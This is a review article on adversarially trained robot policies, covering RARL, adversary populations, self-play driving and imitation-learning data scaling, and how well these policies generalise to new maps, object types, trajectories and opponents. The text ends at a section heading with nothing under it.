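# How adversarially trained robot policies generalise to new maps, object types and trajectories

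## Robot policies, adversaries and what counts as a new environment

A robot policy is a learned rule that maps what a robot observes, such as camera images or joint angles, to what it does next. Engineers mostly train these policies in simulation, because a simulated crash damages no hardware and thousands of copies of the robot can practise at once. The policy then has to work on a real machine, in surroundings that the simulation reproduced only roughly or not at all. Adversarial training adds a second learned policy, the adversary, which earns reward when the robot fails. Depending on the design, the adversary may push the robot, steer another car into its path or rearrange the objects in a room, within limits set by the designer. Researchers hope that a robot policy trained this way will also cope with places, objects and movements that were absent from its training.

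A robot policy's success at a new site can depend heavily on the site's layout and traffic. *Physical AI for Intralogistics* (Abi Hana, Zaitouni and colleagues, 2026) tested a navigation policy for the iw.hub, a compact wheeled robot that carries goods through warehouse aisles. The policy was trained only in simulated sites supplied by the chip company NVIDIA, then installed unchanged on a real robot in the research centre of Idealworks, which develops the iw.hub. The training included no adversary, so the trial provides a baseline for adversarial methods but doesn't test them. Over about 30 runs per scenario, the robot reached its goal in every run on an empty floor, 83.3% of runs through narrow aisles, 71.4% with other robots crossing its path, and 6.7% when parked robots and dollies blocked the route in a serpentine pattern.

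The unfamiliar building seems to explain only a small part of that last figure. In a simulated copy of the same facility, with 22 objects scattered on the floor, the policy succeeded in 82% of episodes, against 58% to 85% in the four NVIDIA sites. Success fell to 51.3% on a simulated copy of the serpentine course, and fell further on the real one. Abi Hana and colleagues caution that the simulated and real courses matched only approximately, so the two percentages are not strictly comparable. The obstacles may also have contributed, because the policy's underlying vision model had no category for a dolly or an iw.hub. The team added both when it retrained the system on the simulated copy, with photorealistic versions of the simulated footage mixed in. The robot then completed the serpentine course in 83.3% of runs, but no experiment separated the effect of the new categories from the effect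 of the other changes.

### Four kinds of novelty

A robot can face a new map, new object types, new trajectories or a new opponent, and success with one of these is weak evidence that it will succeed with the others.

The map is the layout of walls, racks, rooms or streets. *IndustryNav (2025)*, a benchmark of simulated warehouses, compares policies trained on 18 of its 24 scenes with policies trained on all 24. Both are tested on the same start and goal positions in the remaining six scenes. Policies sometimes failed on new routes in scenes they had trained in, and performance dropped further in new scenes. A robot that handles new routes in a familiar warehouse may therefore have learned only that warehouse, so such a test can overstate how well it generalises to new maps.

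Object types are the categories of things the robot has to recognise, avoid or handle. For example, a policy trained with pallets may never have encountered a dolly. Trajectories are the paths and speeds of whatever else moves. They can be new even when the map and object types are familiar, such as when a robot trained around slow forklifts encounters a running person.

Unlike a moving obstacle, an opponent reacts to the robot and gains from the robot's failure. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) study four-legged robots that play a touchdown game on a small field, where a robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. They point out that the opponent's strategy determines which situations arise. A policy that stays within its safety budget against its training opponents may exceed it against a new one.

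The type of test also matters because opponents react to the robot. In a closed-loop test, the robot's actions change what happens next, so if it brakes, the car behind has to respond. In a comparison with recorded data, the other car drives as it did in the recording, whatever the robot does.

Two more terms describe how far a test lies from training. Zero-shot transfer means using a policy in a new setting without further training there. *UrbanVerse* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) trained navigation policies in 160 simulated street scenes built from city-tour videos, then ran them zero-shot on 16 real streets. On one 337-metre mission, the policy needed two human interventions. Out-of-distribution is a stricter term than held-out. A held-out scenario is kept back for testing but may come from the same generator as the training scenarios, whereas an out-of-distribution scenario is unlike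 anything the training process could have produced. If a simulator draws payloads of up to 0.25 kg, a 0.2 kg payload that never came up in training is only held out, while a 0.5 kg payload is out-of-distribution.

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning (2021)* describes a common measure of success called the generalisation gap, which is performance on the training scenarios minus performance on the test scenarios. A policy that fails everywhere has a gap of zero, so interpreting the gap also requires the raw scores.

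### The two training objectives

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and reward. At each time step t, the robot is in some state, takes an action and receives a numerical reward rₜ, and the simulator computes the next state from its physics model. The learning algorithm runs the policy many times, estimates which actions led to a higher total reward than expected, and adjusts the policy's parameters to make those actions more likely. Training doesn't correct the policy's behaviour in states the robot never visits, so the policy can fail in new environments that contain such states.

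The quantity to maximise is the expected return:

J(π, ξ) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here π is the robot policy and ξ is the scenario, including its map, objects and physical settings such as mass and friction. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. E denotes the average over random factors, such as the exact starting position. Ordinary training maximises J for one fixed ξ. Domain randomisation and minimax training both use many scenarios but combine the results differently.

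| Method | Objective | In words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Domain randomisation | max over π of E[ J(π, ξ) ], with ξ drawn from p | Best average return over random scenarios |
| Minimax training | max over π of min over ν of J(π, ν), with ν in N | Best return against the adversary that hurts most |

In the first row, p is the probability distribution from which the simulator draws scenarios, and E averages over those draws. In the second, ν is the adversary's policy, N is the set of adversaries the designer allows, and J(π, ν) is the robot's expected return against ν. The adversary may act once, by fixing the conditions before the episode starts, or at every step, after observing what the robot has just done. Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *RRLS*, a benchmark suite for robust reinforcement learning, treat these as static and dynamic versions of the problem and note that the two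 can lead to different policies in realistic settings.

Suppose nine warehouses in ten are tidy and one is cluttered. A fast policy scores 10 in tidy warehouses and 0 in the cluttered one, averaging 9. A careful policy scores 8 and 6, averaging 7.8. Domain randomisation selects the fast policy for its higher average. Minimax training, with an adversary that can choose the warehouse, selects the careful one because its worst score is 6 rather than 0.

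The designer still has to decide what to include, by choosing the ranges in domain randomisation and N in minimax training. *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer (2019)* gives evidence that the choice of ranges strongly affects how the policy performs on a real robot. Minimax training reduces to ordinary training if the adversary has no power, but an adversary with unlimited power can stop the robot from ever succeeding, which leaves it nothing to learn from.

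### Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning

The usual starting point for this line of work is RARL, introduced in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017). Control theorists had long treated disturbances as moves by a hostile nature, and Jun Morimoto and Kenji Doya brought that view into reinforcement learning in 2005. RARL applied it to deep neural networks that control simulated bodies with several joints.

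They argue that a simulator always gets some of the physics wrong, and that the error acts on the robot much as an extra force would. If the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the robot experiences something like a push against its motion. A policy that can withstand every such push should therefore withstand the errors too. Trying every possible push is infeasible, so the team trained an adversary to find the damaging ones. They related this to conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average performance over the worst fixed fraction of scenarios. Rewarding the adversary for lowering the robot's return steers training towards that fraction without a separate search, and a stronger adversary steers it towards worse scenarios.

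Training alternates between the two policies:

1. Both policies start with random parameters.
2. The adversary's policy stays fixed for a number of updates while the robot policy learns to earn more reward against it.
3. The robot policy then stays fixed while the adversary learns, with the robot's reward, sign reversed, as its own.
4. The cycle repeats, for 500 iterations on most of the bodies.

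The adversary could apply forces only at chosen points, which were the foot of Hopper, a one-legged figure, and the torso and both feet of HalfCheetah, a flat two-legged runner. Its learned behaviour on Hopper was fairly easy to interpret. It pushed horizontally against the motion while Hopper was in the air, and it counteracted gravity when the foot touched the ground, which reduced the foot's grip.

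Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per body from different random starts and compared them with policies from the same learning algorithm without an adversary. In conditions identical to training, with no disturbance, the best RARL policy outscored the best ordinary policy by 3% to 8% on three of six bodies. It scored 5,444 against 5,093 on HalfCheetah, 5,854 against 5,418 on Walker2d, a two-legged walker, and 5,482 against 5,299 on the four-legged Ant, which the published conference version adds. Scores on Hopper and Swimmer were about 1% lower with the adversary, and both methods reached the maximum of 1,000 on a pole-balancing task.

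To test generalisation, the team trained HalfCheetah with a torso mass of 6.36 and tested it with masses from about 3 to 8. They ran similar tests on the other bodies and with different ground friction. Ordinary policies lost much of their reward as friction moved away from its training value, while RARL policies lost less. When mass and friction changed together, RARL policies earned more than ordinary ones for most combinations on Hopper and HalfCheetah, the two bodies tested.

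Later comparisons have been less favourable to RARL, partly because they include domain randomisation, which the 2017 experiments did not. Zouitine and colleagues retrained RARL on five simulated bodies and varied three physical parameters of each. They scaled the scores so that ordinary training gets 0 and M2TD3, a more recent minimax method, gets 1. In the worst conditions RARL scored 0.33 and domain randomisation 0.52, but results varied so much between training runs that the order could easily be chance. The gap in average scores is harder to attribute to chance. RARL averaged −0.30, which is worse than training with no adversary, while domain randomisation averaged 1.68. M2TD3 beat ordinary training on both measures, so the weakness seems to lie more in how RARL pursues the minimax objective than in the objective itself.

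Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, found a similar ranking of methods with a simulated drone carrying a payload on a cable. They tested it with twice the largest payload and cable length used in training, and twice the range of random disturbances. Ordinary policies crashed in 40% of episodes, RARL policies in 25% and randomised ones in 12%. Their own method, which gives extra weight to simulated conditions where the policy does badly but limits how far this weighting can drift, had no crashes. These rates are based on 20 episodes, so the gap between RARL and randomisation amounts to a few crashes.

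All of these tests changed the physics. Hopper has no map, objects or other agents, and making its torso heavier changes only a parameter. The argument that connects RARL to generalisation also depends on the change being physical, because a wrong friction value resembles an extra force, while a wall in an unexpected place or a dolly that the robot's vision model cannot classify does not. RARL's results are evidence about friction and mass, and extending them to new buildings would require a different adversary and a different test.

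In *Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play (2026)*, the adversary changes the tabletop scene in front of the robot arm, not the arm itself. It has no access to the altered scenes that the researchers keep for testing.

### What may transfer

An adversarial training run can produce more than one useful thing. The obvious one is the robot policy, which performs a task such as driving, walking or picking up a cup.

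Many systems also contain a safety policy, trained only to keep the robot out of failure states, whatever its task. It is usually part of a safety filter, a runtime check that lets the task policy act unless its action would lead to failure, in which case the safety policy takes over. Wu and colleagues first train the safety policy against an opponent that tries to make the robot fail, then train the task policy on the touchdown game with the filter in place. Because the safety policy is not trained on the touchdown game, it could in principle serve a robot with another task, but its protection still depends on what its training opponent was able to do.

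The third policy that adversarial training produces is the adversary, which developers often discard. If it can find failures in buildings or robots it never trained with, it is a ready-made testing tool. But it may equally have learned only the weaknesses of the policy it trained against. Success for one of these policies does not guarantee success for the others. For example, a robot could navigate a new warehouse well while its safety policy misjudges the unfamiliar machines there.

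Researchers offer four explanations of why training on many scenarios should help in new ones. A robot policy trained against a single adversary can overfit to that adversary's behaviour, so training against several should prepare it better for opponents it has not met. Broad random variation may be enough without an adversary, because a wide enough range of simulated scenarios makes the real world look like one more variation. Scenarios that are hard but solvable may teach the most, since a robot learns little from tasks it always completes or that no policy could complete. Realism may matter more than difficulty, because practice with plausible traffic, people and objects prepares a robot for what it will actually meet. The objection is that adversarial training can make robots worse, by making their behaviour overcautious or unstable and by using training time on disturbances that never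 occur in ordinary operation.

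## The case for training against several adversaries

A robot that trains against one adversary can earn a high reward by learning a counter-move that may be useless against anything else. The argument for training against several adversaries is that no single counter-move defeats them all, so the robot has to find behaviour that works against the whole group.

### A robot in the wind

Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, illustrate the problem with a robot that walks east while an adversary controls the wind. If the wind blows steadily from the north with a force of 20 newtons, the robot learns to lean north with equal force and walks straight. If the wind then switches to the south, the wind and the lean together push the robot north with 40 newtons, and the robot falls if it can withstand only 30.

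The robot could instead walk slowly with its feet wide apart and survive wind from either side. Suppose the possible gaits earn these rewards:

| Gait | North wind | South wind | Average if each blows half the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lean north | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Lean south | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Wide stance | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Training against a north wind alone teaches the robot to lean north. The adversary then learns to blow from the south, the robot learns to lean south, and the two can repeat this cycle without the robot ever adopting the wide stance. With two adversaries, one for each direction, the wide stance earns the most, even if one wind blows somewhat more often than the other. If the north wind blows in a fraction p of episodes, leaning north earns 10p on average and leaning south earns 10(1 − p), so the wide stance is best when p is between 0.3 and 0.7.

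In game theory, a pure strategy is one fixed policy, and a mixed strategy is a probability distribution over policies, from which the player draws one for each game. RARL and most of its successors look for a pair of pure strategies. The more general problem allows both sides to mix:

max over P of min over Q of E[ J(π, ν) ], with π drawn from P and ν drawn from Q

P is a distribution over robot policies and Q is a distribution over adversaries. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own. The wind game has no such pair in pure strategies, because the robot's best response to a fixed wind is to lean against it, and the adversary's best response to a fixed lean is to reverse the wind. If the adversary chooses each of the two winds half the time and the robot uses the wide stance, neither can gain by switching.

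Adding randomness to a single adversary's actions does not solve this, because learned policies for continuous control usually add random noise at every time step. If the adversary controls the wind, the resulting gusts change direction many times a second and largely cancel out. To prepare for a steady wind from an unknown side, the robot needs an adversary that picks a direction at the start of an episode and keeps it.

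### Robustness via Adversary Populations

Vinitsky and colleagues call their method RAP, for Robustness via Adversary Populations. It works as follows:

1. The robot policy and n adversaries start with random parameters.
2. At the start of each episode, the program draws one of the n adversaries, all equally likely.
3. The robot and that adversary act together until the episode ends. The adversary adds its own action to the robot's motor commands, up to a quarter of the robot's maximum, and receives the robot's reward with the sign reversed.
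4. After a batch of episodes, the learning algorithm updates the robot policy using all of them and each adversary using only the episodes it took part in.
5. The cycle repeats from step 2.

The adversaries differ because of their random starting parameters and chance during learning, not because the reward requires it. But if the robot adapts too closely to one adversary, another can earn more reward by exploiting the weakness this creates, which should make the adversaries more varied.

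To check for overfitting, the team used a cross-play test. They repeated the training from different random seeds and tested each robot policy against adversaries from the other runs. With one adversary per run, policies scored high against the adversary they had trained with and very low against the others. A developer who looked only at the reward at the end of training would see the high scores and conclude that the policy was robust. With three adversaries per run, policies did well against adversaries from every seed.

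Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that the adversaries trained in groups might be weaker, which would also produce high scores. They therefore tested the policies with no adversary, under changed physics. There were eight held-out tests for each of three simulated bodies, and each test combined high friction on some parts of the body or the floor with low friction on the rest. The table gives average rewards over ten seeds.

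| Training | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Ant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No adversary | 472 | 5,592 | 2,908 |
| One adversary | 913 | 5,664 | 3,206 |
| Three adversaries | 1,598 | 6,046 | 3,272 |
| Five adversaries | 1,565 | 6,406 | 3,203 |
| Domain randomisation | 1,636 | 3,656 | 3,613 |

On Hopper, training against three adversaries earned 75% more reward than training against one. The best population beat the single adversary by 13% on HalfCheetah and by only 2% on Ant, where five adversaries did no better than one. Domain randomisation did better than adversarial training on Hopper and Ant, but it had the advantage of training on the friction range that the test values came from. On HalfCheetah it did worse than ordinary training, apparently because the policy specialised in low friction at the expense of other conditions.

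The Hopper average also combines very different results. Policies trained with three adversaries scored between 2,080 and 2,240 on five of the tests but only about 600 on the other three, where policies trained with no adversary scored about 550. Training with three adversaries therefore gave almost no protection against some changes in friction. Domain randomisation scored between 1,560 and 1,710 on all eight tests, so it was the more dependable method despite a nearly identical average.

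Vinitsky and colleagues tried up to eleven adversaries on Hopper. Test rewards rose as the number of adversaries increased to three, then generally declined. This may be because the total amount of simulation stayed the same, so each adversary in a larger group trained less, but the experiments did not establish this. They also said they had no compelling theory of why several adversaries help.

### A four-legged robot that chases

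RAP's adversaries disturb the robot's own movements, whereas Tang, Tan and Harada (2020), in *Learning Agile Locomotion via Adversarial Training*, used opponents that move around the robot. A simulated Laikago, a four-legged robot with 12 motors, learned to chase a small evader with a top speed of 2 metres per second. They describe a problem with using one evader that resembles the wind example. If an evader makes the robot fall by darting to its right, the robot may learn to lean right all the time. The next evader escapes to the left, and as the robot learns to counter that, it forgets how to counter the first move. This loss of an earlier skill during new training is called catastrophic forgetting.

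Training ran for three generations, starting with a target that stood still. The team trained eight evaders for each of the two later generations, 16 in all. They added four of each eight to the robot's training group and kept the rest for testing. Every evader started from random parameters and trained with its own catching distance, between 0.5 and 1 metre. This was meant to encourage some evaders to dodge at close range and others to run in wide circles.

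The finished robot caught 97% of targets that followed unseen sine-shaped paths and 98% of the held-out evaders. A robot trained with a single evader caught 65% and 51%, respectively. The best of three robots trained with hand-placed targets and no adversary caught 61% and 30%. The single evader had specialised in a sideways dodge, which a robot can defeat by running fast. The robot trained against it ran fast but could not turn sharply enough to follow a curving path.

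The sine paths are better evidence of generalisation than the held-out evaders, because no evader in training produced such paths. The held-out evaders came from the same procedure as the training group and had learned to escape from earlier versions of the robot under test, so their tactics probably resembled ones it had trained against. All the tests took place in simulation.

### Why several adversaries might help

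Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that a population of adversaries may approximate a mixed strategy, or that a larger group may be more likely to contain a strong adversary. Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023) develop the second idea in *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*. They prove that if training could always find the most damaging adversary, using several would lead to the same minimax solution as using one, so the advantage of a group must come from how training searches for adversaries. A single adversary improves in small steps and can settle on a mediocre attack, while several start in different places and may find different attacks.

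They also estimate how many adversaries the search needs if it draws them at random without training them. Suppose each draw has probability q of landing close enough to the worst attack. The chance that m draws all miss is (1 − q)ᵐ, so with q = 5% it takes 59 draws to have a 95% chance of at least one success. Training moves adversaries towards damaging attacks, which may be why RAP needed only three.

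The two explanations are compatible. The proof assumes that the adversary finds its best attack against every robot policy under consideration. Such an adversary would also lead the robot to the wide stance in the wind example. In practice, the adversary and the robot learn gradually in response to each other, which starts the circling, and training against a group of adversaries that contains both winds interrupts it.

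Vinitsky and colleagues asked whether the benefit would disappear if one adversary could play a mixed strategy, for instance by receiving a random number as an extra input. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* (2026) describes such networks, which turn random noise into an action and can represent very varied distributions. To imitate the wind, such an adversary would have to keep the same random number for a whole episode. The robot can also play a mixed strategy. In *COvolve* (2026), a language model writes policies as programs, and the system stores them and calculates the mixture whose average performance in its worst generated environment is highest.

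Dong and colleagues also argue that RAP gives too little weight to the most dangerous adversaries, because it averages over all of them. Their method, ROLAH, updates the robot only on episodes with the few adversaries that currently hurt it most. To compare methods, they froze each finished robot policy and trained new adversaries to defeat it. This is a harder test than cross-play, because the attacker can adapt to the policy's weaknesses. On Hopper, the score (higher is better) was 0.42 with no adversary in training, 0.54 with one, 0.70 with RAP and 0.84 with ROLAH. On Walker2d, RAP scored 0.34, the same as a single adversary, while ROLAH scored 0.68. With no disturbance, RAP scored 0.43 on Walker2d, compared with 0.85 for ordinary training.

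These results suggest that which adversaries a policy trains against matters as much as having several, but evidence on the best choice conflicts. *Generalization in Transfer Learning* (Ada, Ugur and Akin, 2021) describes earlier experiments by Shioya and colleagues, who also trained Hopper and Walker2d with multiple adversaries. Learning from the episodes with the lowest rewards gave the worst results in those experiments.

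### Remembering old opponents

Overfitting is easy to see in recent studies of drones that chase each other. In *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, Gavin, Lacroix and Bronz (2026) trained a net-carrying pursuer and an evader together, each against only the latest version of the other. In a simulated arena 40 metres across, the pursuer caught its learned opponent in 66.5% of episodes but a hovering drone in only 20.7%. A standard rule that flies straight at the target caught the hovering drone every time.

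The evader had always tried to flee, so the pursuer had probably never practised against a stationary target. A second pursuer, trained in an arena 8 metres across, caught the hovering drone in 90.7% of episodes, possibly because the closer boundaries made its training opponent slow down more often. Gavin and colleagues attribute the overfitting partly to training against only the latest opponent and suggest adding more varied opponents.

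Sánchez Roncero, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games*, tested that remedy. They froze and kept every earlier pursuer and evader, then trained each new policy against a mixture of the stored opponents. One version drew opponents equally. The other favoured difficult ones, using the probability

pⱼ = 0.7/N + 0.3 cⱼ² / (c₁² + … + c_N²)

where N is the number of entries in the pool and cⱼ is the share of episodes that the current policy fails to win against opponent j. The first term ensures that easy opponents never drop out of training altogether. A third method trained against only the latest opponent, with the same number of training steps.

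After 13 generations, the team ran each method's final policies against those of the other two and recorded the lower of its pursuer and evader win rates. The method that favoured difficult opponents scored 0.59, the one that drew opponents with equal probability scored 0.40, and the one that trained against the latest opponent scored 0.27. When the drones started from 60 other arrangements, the scores fell to 0.44, 0.19 and 0.15 respectively. Pursuers trained with stored opponents also kept more of their ability to catch evaders from earlier generations.

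The team kept one type of evader, which steers away from the pursuer and the walls by a fixed rule, out of policy training. The version trained more often against difficult opponents did best against it, but this was not a fully independent test because the team had used this evader when choosing the sampling settings. The same version had trouble with hovering drones. Hovering, circling and figure-eight targets shared one difficulty score, so success against the moving targets reduced practice against hovering ones. Giving hovering drones their own score restored the lost captures. A robot can therefore fail to learn how to deal with an opponent in its training pool if that opponent appears too rarely.

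In flights with real drones, the pursuer whose training favoured difficult opponents caught hovering and circling targets in all ten attempts and the rule-based evader in four of five. There were too few flights with the other methods' pursuers to rank the methods on hardware.

A second drone study, *AgilePE* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), ranked the methods differently. It trained a pursuer to keep an evader in its field of view, and again compared training against the latest opponent with training against stored opponents, drawn either with equal probability or by difficulty. With equal amounts of training data, the latest-opponent method had the best average against learned opponents, both as pursuer and as evader. It still showed forgetting: in one run, the pursuer kept a fixed evader in view 73% of the time after 10,000 updates but 54% at the end of training, and in another the figure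 fell from 71% to 43%. Its evaders also did worse against a simple scripted pursuer, which kept them in view 12% of the time, compared with 5% to 6% for evaders trained with stored opponents.

*AgilePE* used only two seeds per method, so its ranking of the methods is uncertain. The two studies also trained against the latest opponent in different ways. Sánchez Roncero and colleagues froze one opponent for a whole stage of 50 million steps, while Tang, Chen and colleagues updated both drones together, so the opponent kept changing, which may have added some variety. Both studies used arenas without obstacles, and Sánchez Roncero and colleagues retrained their drones before testing them in a larger arena. The results are therefore relevant to new opponents and trajectories, but much less so to new maps or object types.

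### Improving a single adversary

Ada and colleagues keep one adversary and try to prevent overfitting in other ways. They save copies of the policy throughout training and choose the one that does best on validation tasks lying between the training and target conditions, and they reward varied behaviour during adversarial training. With both measures, a Hopper trained with a torso mass of about 3.5 could hop with masses from 1 to 9. With early stopping and smaller learning updates but no adversary, the range was 1 to 6. They found that this simpler approach beat RARL without such measures, so some of the weakness of single-adversary training may come from training for too long. Choosing a copy this way requires some idea of how the target conditions will differ, which a developer may not have.

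*Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance with Bounded Rationality Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts with an adversary that often acts at random and gradually makes it more competent. The adversary controls a moving obstacle that a four-legged robot has to avoid, and the test course has two static obstacles that were absent from training. The robot succeeded more often during training than one trained with RARL, but the two robots faced different adversaries, and an adversary that often acts at random is easier to beat.

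*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RACER, a method that changes the adversary's reward from −r to −(r + R). Here r is the robot's reward and R measures how close the robot is to failure, for instance how far its torso has dropped below a safe height. The adversary loses reward when the robot is about to fall, so it learns to push less in those states, and the robot spends more of its training on situations it can recover from. RACER also penalises large disagreements between the two networks that estimate future reward, because adversarial disturbances tend to increase these disagreements and bias learning.

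To test RACER against a stronger opponent than it met in training, the team froze each finished robot policy and continued training an adversary against it. The table shows average rewards over five seeds, with standard deviations. QARL is the earlier single-adversary method that RACER builds on.

| Task | RARL | QARL | RACER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walker-Run | 258 ± 50 | 254 ± 47 | 300 ± 47 |
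| Hopper-Stand | 153 ± 112 | 145 ± 196 | 190 ± 191 |
| Cheetah-Run | 268 ± 52 | 293 ± 42 | 310 ± 27 |
| Cartpole-Balance | 498 ± 1 | 498 ± 1 | 499 ± 0.3 |

RACER had the highest average on all four tasks, but most of its leads are smaller than one standard deviation, and the methods are practically tied on Cartpole. It also had the highest average when the team changed physical properties such as mass and friction without an adversary. The policies trained without an adversary were not tested against the new attacker, so the experiment cannot show how much adversarial training itself improved resistance to attack. All the adversarial methods in the comparison used a single adversary, and RACER has not yet been compared with RAP or ROLAH in the same test.

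## The case for broad variation without an adversary

In the friction tests by Vinitsky and colleagues, domain randomisation beat adversarial populations on two of three simulated bodies, which raises the question of whether a robot needs an adversary at all. The argument for broad variation alone is that a policy fails in a new place mainly because its training contained nothing similar. On this view, if training covers enough buildings, objects and traffic, most new sites will resemble something the robot has already practised, and using an adversary to search for failures will add little.

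Like a random generator, an adversary can produce only what the designer has allowed, so its advantage is finding bad cases sooner. Suppose a dangerous situation arises by chance once in 10,000 episodes. A million episodes will contain about 100 examples without any search, but 1,000 episodes have a 90% chance of containing none. Broad variation should therefore work best where a policy can practise many episodes quickly, as in a fast driving simulator. It's less obvious that it can work for robot arms that learn from human demonstrations, because every example takes someone's time.

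### Data scaling laws for robot arms

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) measured how much variety such a robot needs. People demonstrated each task with a hand-held gripper, and a neural network learned to reproduce their movements from camera images. The training used no adversary, simulator or reward. The two main tasks were pouring water from a bottle into a mug and placing a computer mouse on a mouse pad.

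For each task, the team collected three sets of demonstrations: 32 objects in one environment, one object in 32 environments, and 32 environments each with a different object. They recorded about 120 demonstrations per object or environment. They trained separate policies on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of the objects, environments or object-environment pairs, using varying fractions of the demonstrations, and tested them on a real robot arm with objects or in environments absent from training. Testers gave each step up to three points, and the score is the share of available points. The team tested the policies in random order to limit bias.

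Policies trained with eight objects scored above 0.8 on new objects, and those trained with 32 scored above 0.9. New environments were harder, with smaller gains from each addition when there were few to begin with. In all three settings, the results roughly followed a power law:

1 − S ≈ βX⁻ᵃ

S is the score, so 1 − S is the gap to a perfect score. X is the number of training objects, environments or environment-object pairs, and β and a are constants fitted to the data. A larger a means that the gap shrinks faster as X increases.

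Two published figures for the mouse task give an estimate of a. A policy trained on 32 pairs scored 0.933, and the team's fitted curve reaches 0.99 at 1,191 pairs. The gap therefore shrinks from 0.067 to 0.010 while the number of pairs grows 37-fold:

a ≈ ln(0.067 / 0.010) / ln(1,191 / 32) ≈ 0.53

Each doubling of the number of pairs cuts the gap by roughly 30% (a factor of 2⁻⁰·⁵³, or about 0.69). Going from 32 to 64 pairs would raise the score from 0.933 to about 0.95, though this is only an estimate, because the measured score of 0.933 may not lie exactly on the fitted curve. Halving the gap would take almost four times as many pairs.

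The prediction for 1,191 pairs is also a long extrapolation from six data points. The formula assumes that enough variety would eventually remove every error. If some errors have another cause, such as an imprecise gripper, the score will level off earlier.

Extra demonstrations in familiar settings soon stopped helping. The team had more than 6,400 demonstrations per task, from 16 environments with four objects in each, but performance levelled off at about 800. They recommend visiting as many environments as possible, with one new object and 50 demonstrations in each. Four people spent one afternoon collecting data this way for two further tasks, folding towels and unplugging chargers. The resulting policies succeeded in 87.5% and 90% of attempts, respectively, in eight new environments.

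These results are good evidence for coverage, with two limits. The new objects always belonged to a familiar category, so the robot was tested on new bottles but never on a new type of object. The policies also started from DINOv2, a vision model pretrained on a huge collection of images. When the team trained the same vision network from scratch, the score on the pouring task fell from 0.90 to 0.03, so the 32 environments were enough only because of that pretraining.

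### A later test, and a case for targeting failures

In *RoboPocket*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated the mouse task with 1,600 demonstrations across 64 environment-object pairs. Performance in new settings again improved roughly as a power law, with correlations of −0.962 and −0.882 in two fits. A correlation of −1 would mean the points lay exactly on a falling straight line on logarithmic axes. This supports the earlier result but doesn't extend it to harder tasks.

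The rest of the *RoboPocket* study suggests that variety alone is inefficient. A phone attached to the hand-held gripper shows the path the policy would take next. If the user sees a mistake coming, they demonstrate the correct movement from that point, and the system updates the policy within minutes. Across four other tasks, this method was up to twice as data-efficient as adding ordinary demonstrations. The user does part of an adversary's job by looking for situations in which the policy fails.

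The corrections also helped in scenes where the user hadn't made any. On a block-sorting task, 48 corrections from a single scene raised the score in other scenes from 0.66 to 0.87. Spreading 48 corrections over four scenes raised it to 0.93, so variety and targeting both seem to have helped. But targeted corrections can also make a policy worse. When an expert watched videos of failed towel-folding attempts and then recorded corrections, the score fell from 0.73 to 0.50, while corrections guided by the phone display raised it to 0.88.

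### Self-play on the road

Driving simulators can supply far more practice than human demonstrators can. In self-play, copies of one policy control all the vehicles, so the traffic becomes more skilled as the policy improves. Unlike in adversarial training, each vehicle earns reward for reaching its own destination safely and gains nothing when another crashes.

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy this way in a simulator called Gigaflow. The policy drove 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. The eight training maps had only 136 kilometres of road in total, so the vehicles covered each kilometre an average of almost 12 million times. The program stretched, skewed and mirrored the maps to vary them.

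Much of the variety came from the traffic. Each map held up to 150 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, all controlled by the same neural network. At the start, the program gave each one a type and a random set of reward weights, such as how much it lost for a collision or for running a red light. As a result, some drove cautiously, others ignored traffic lights, and a few drove against the flow. Each could observe its own weights but not the others', so it had to cope with traffic without knowing how the others tended to drive.

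Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then ran the policy zero-shot on three public benchmarks. The training maps were variants of the maps in one benchmark, CARLA, so only the other two test new maps. On nuPlan, which is based on recorded driving in four cities, the policy scored 93.8 out of 100, compared with 92.1 for PDM-Closed, a planner built from hand-written rules. On Waymax, which uses scenes recorded by the robotaxi company Waymo, it collided in 187 of 44,097 scenes. The team judged that the policy could have avoided only five of those collisions, and that it was at fault in those five. These are impressive results for a policy that had never trained on real roads or human driving, although each nuPlan and Waymax scene lasts only 8 to 14 seconds.

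Most driving is routine, so even Gigaflow's learning algorithm discards up to 80% of its samples, keeping those where an action turned out much better or worse than expected. This concentrates learning on informative moments, but it doesn't create them as an adversary would.

Gigaflow's results don't show how much the variety of roads contributed, because the system differed from earlier ones in many ways. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) isolated part of this effect in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, training self-play policies on between 10 and 50,000 Waymo scenes with the same reward. With more training scenes, the rate of at-fault collisions in new scenes fell from 14% to between 0.5% and 1%. In tests where the other road users replayed recorded human movements, the rate of collisions of any kind fell from 25.2% to 2%.

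That is strong support for coverage, but vehicles in self-play can still settle on habits that work among themselves and clash with human driving, and more scenes may not solve this. Cornelisse and colleagues added a penalty for departing from a second policy trained on 30 minutes of human driving. At-fault collisions with replayed human traffic fell from 2.1% to 0.7%.

### Generated traffic on existing maps

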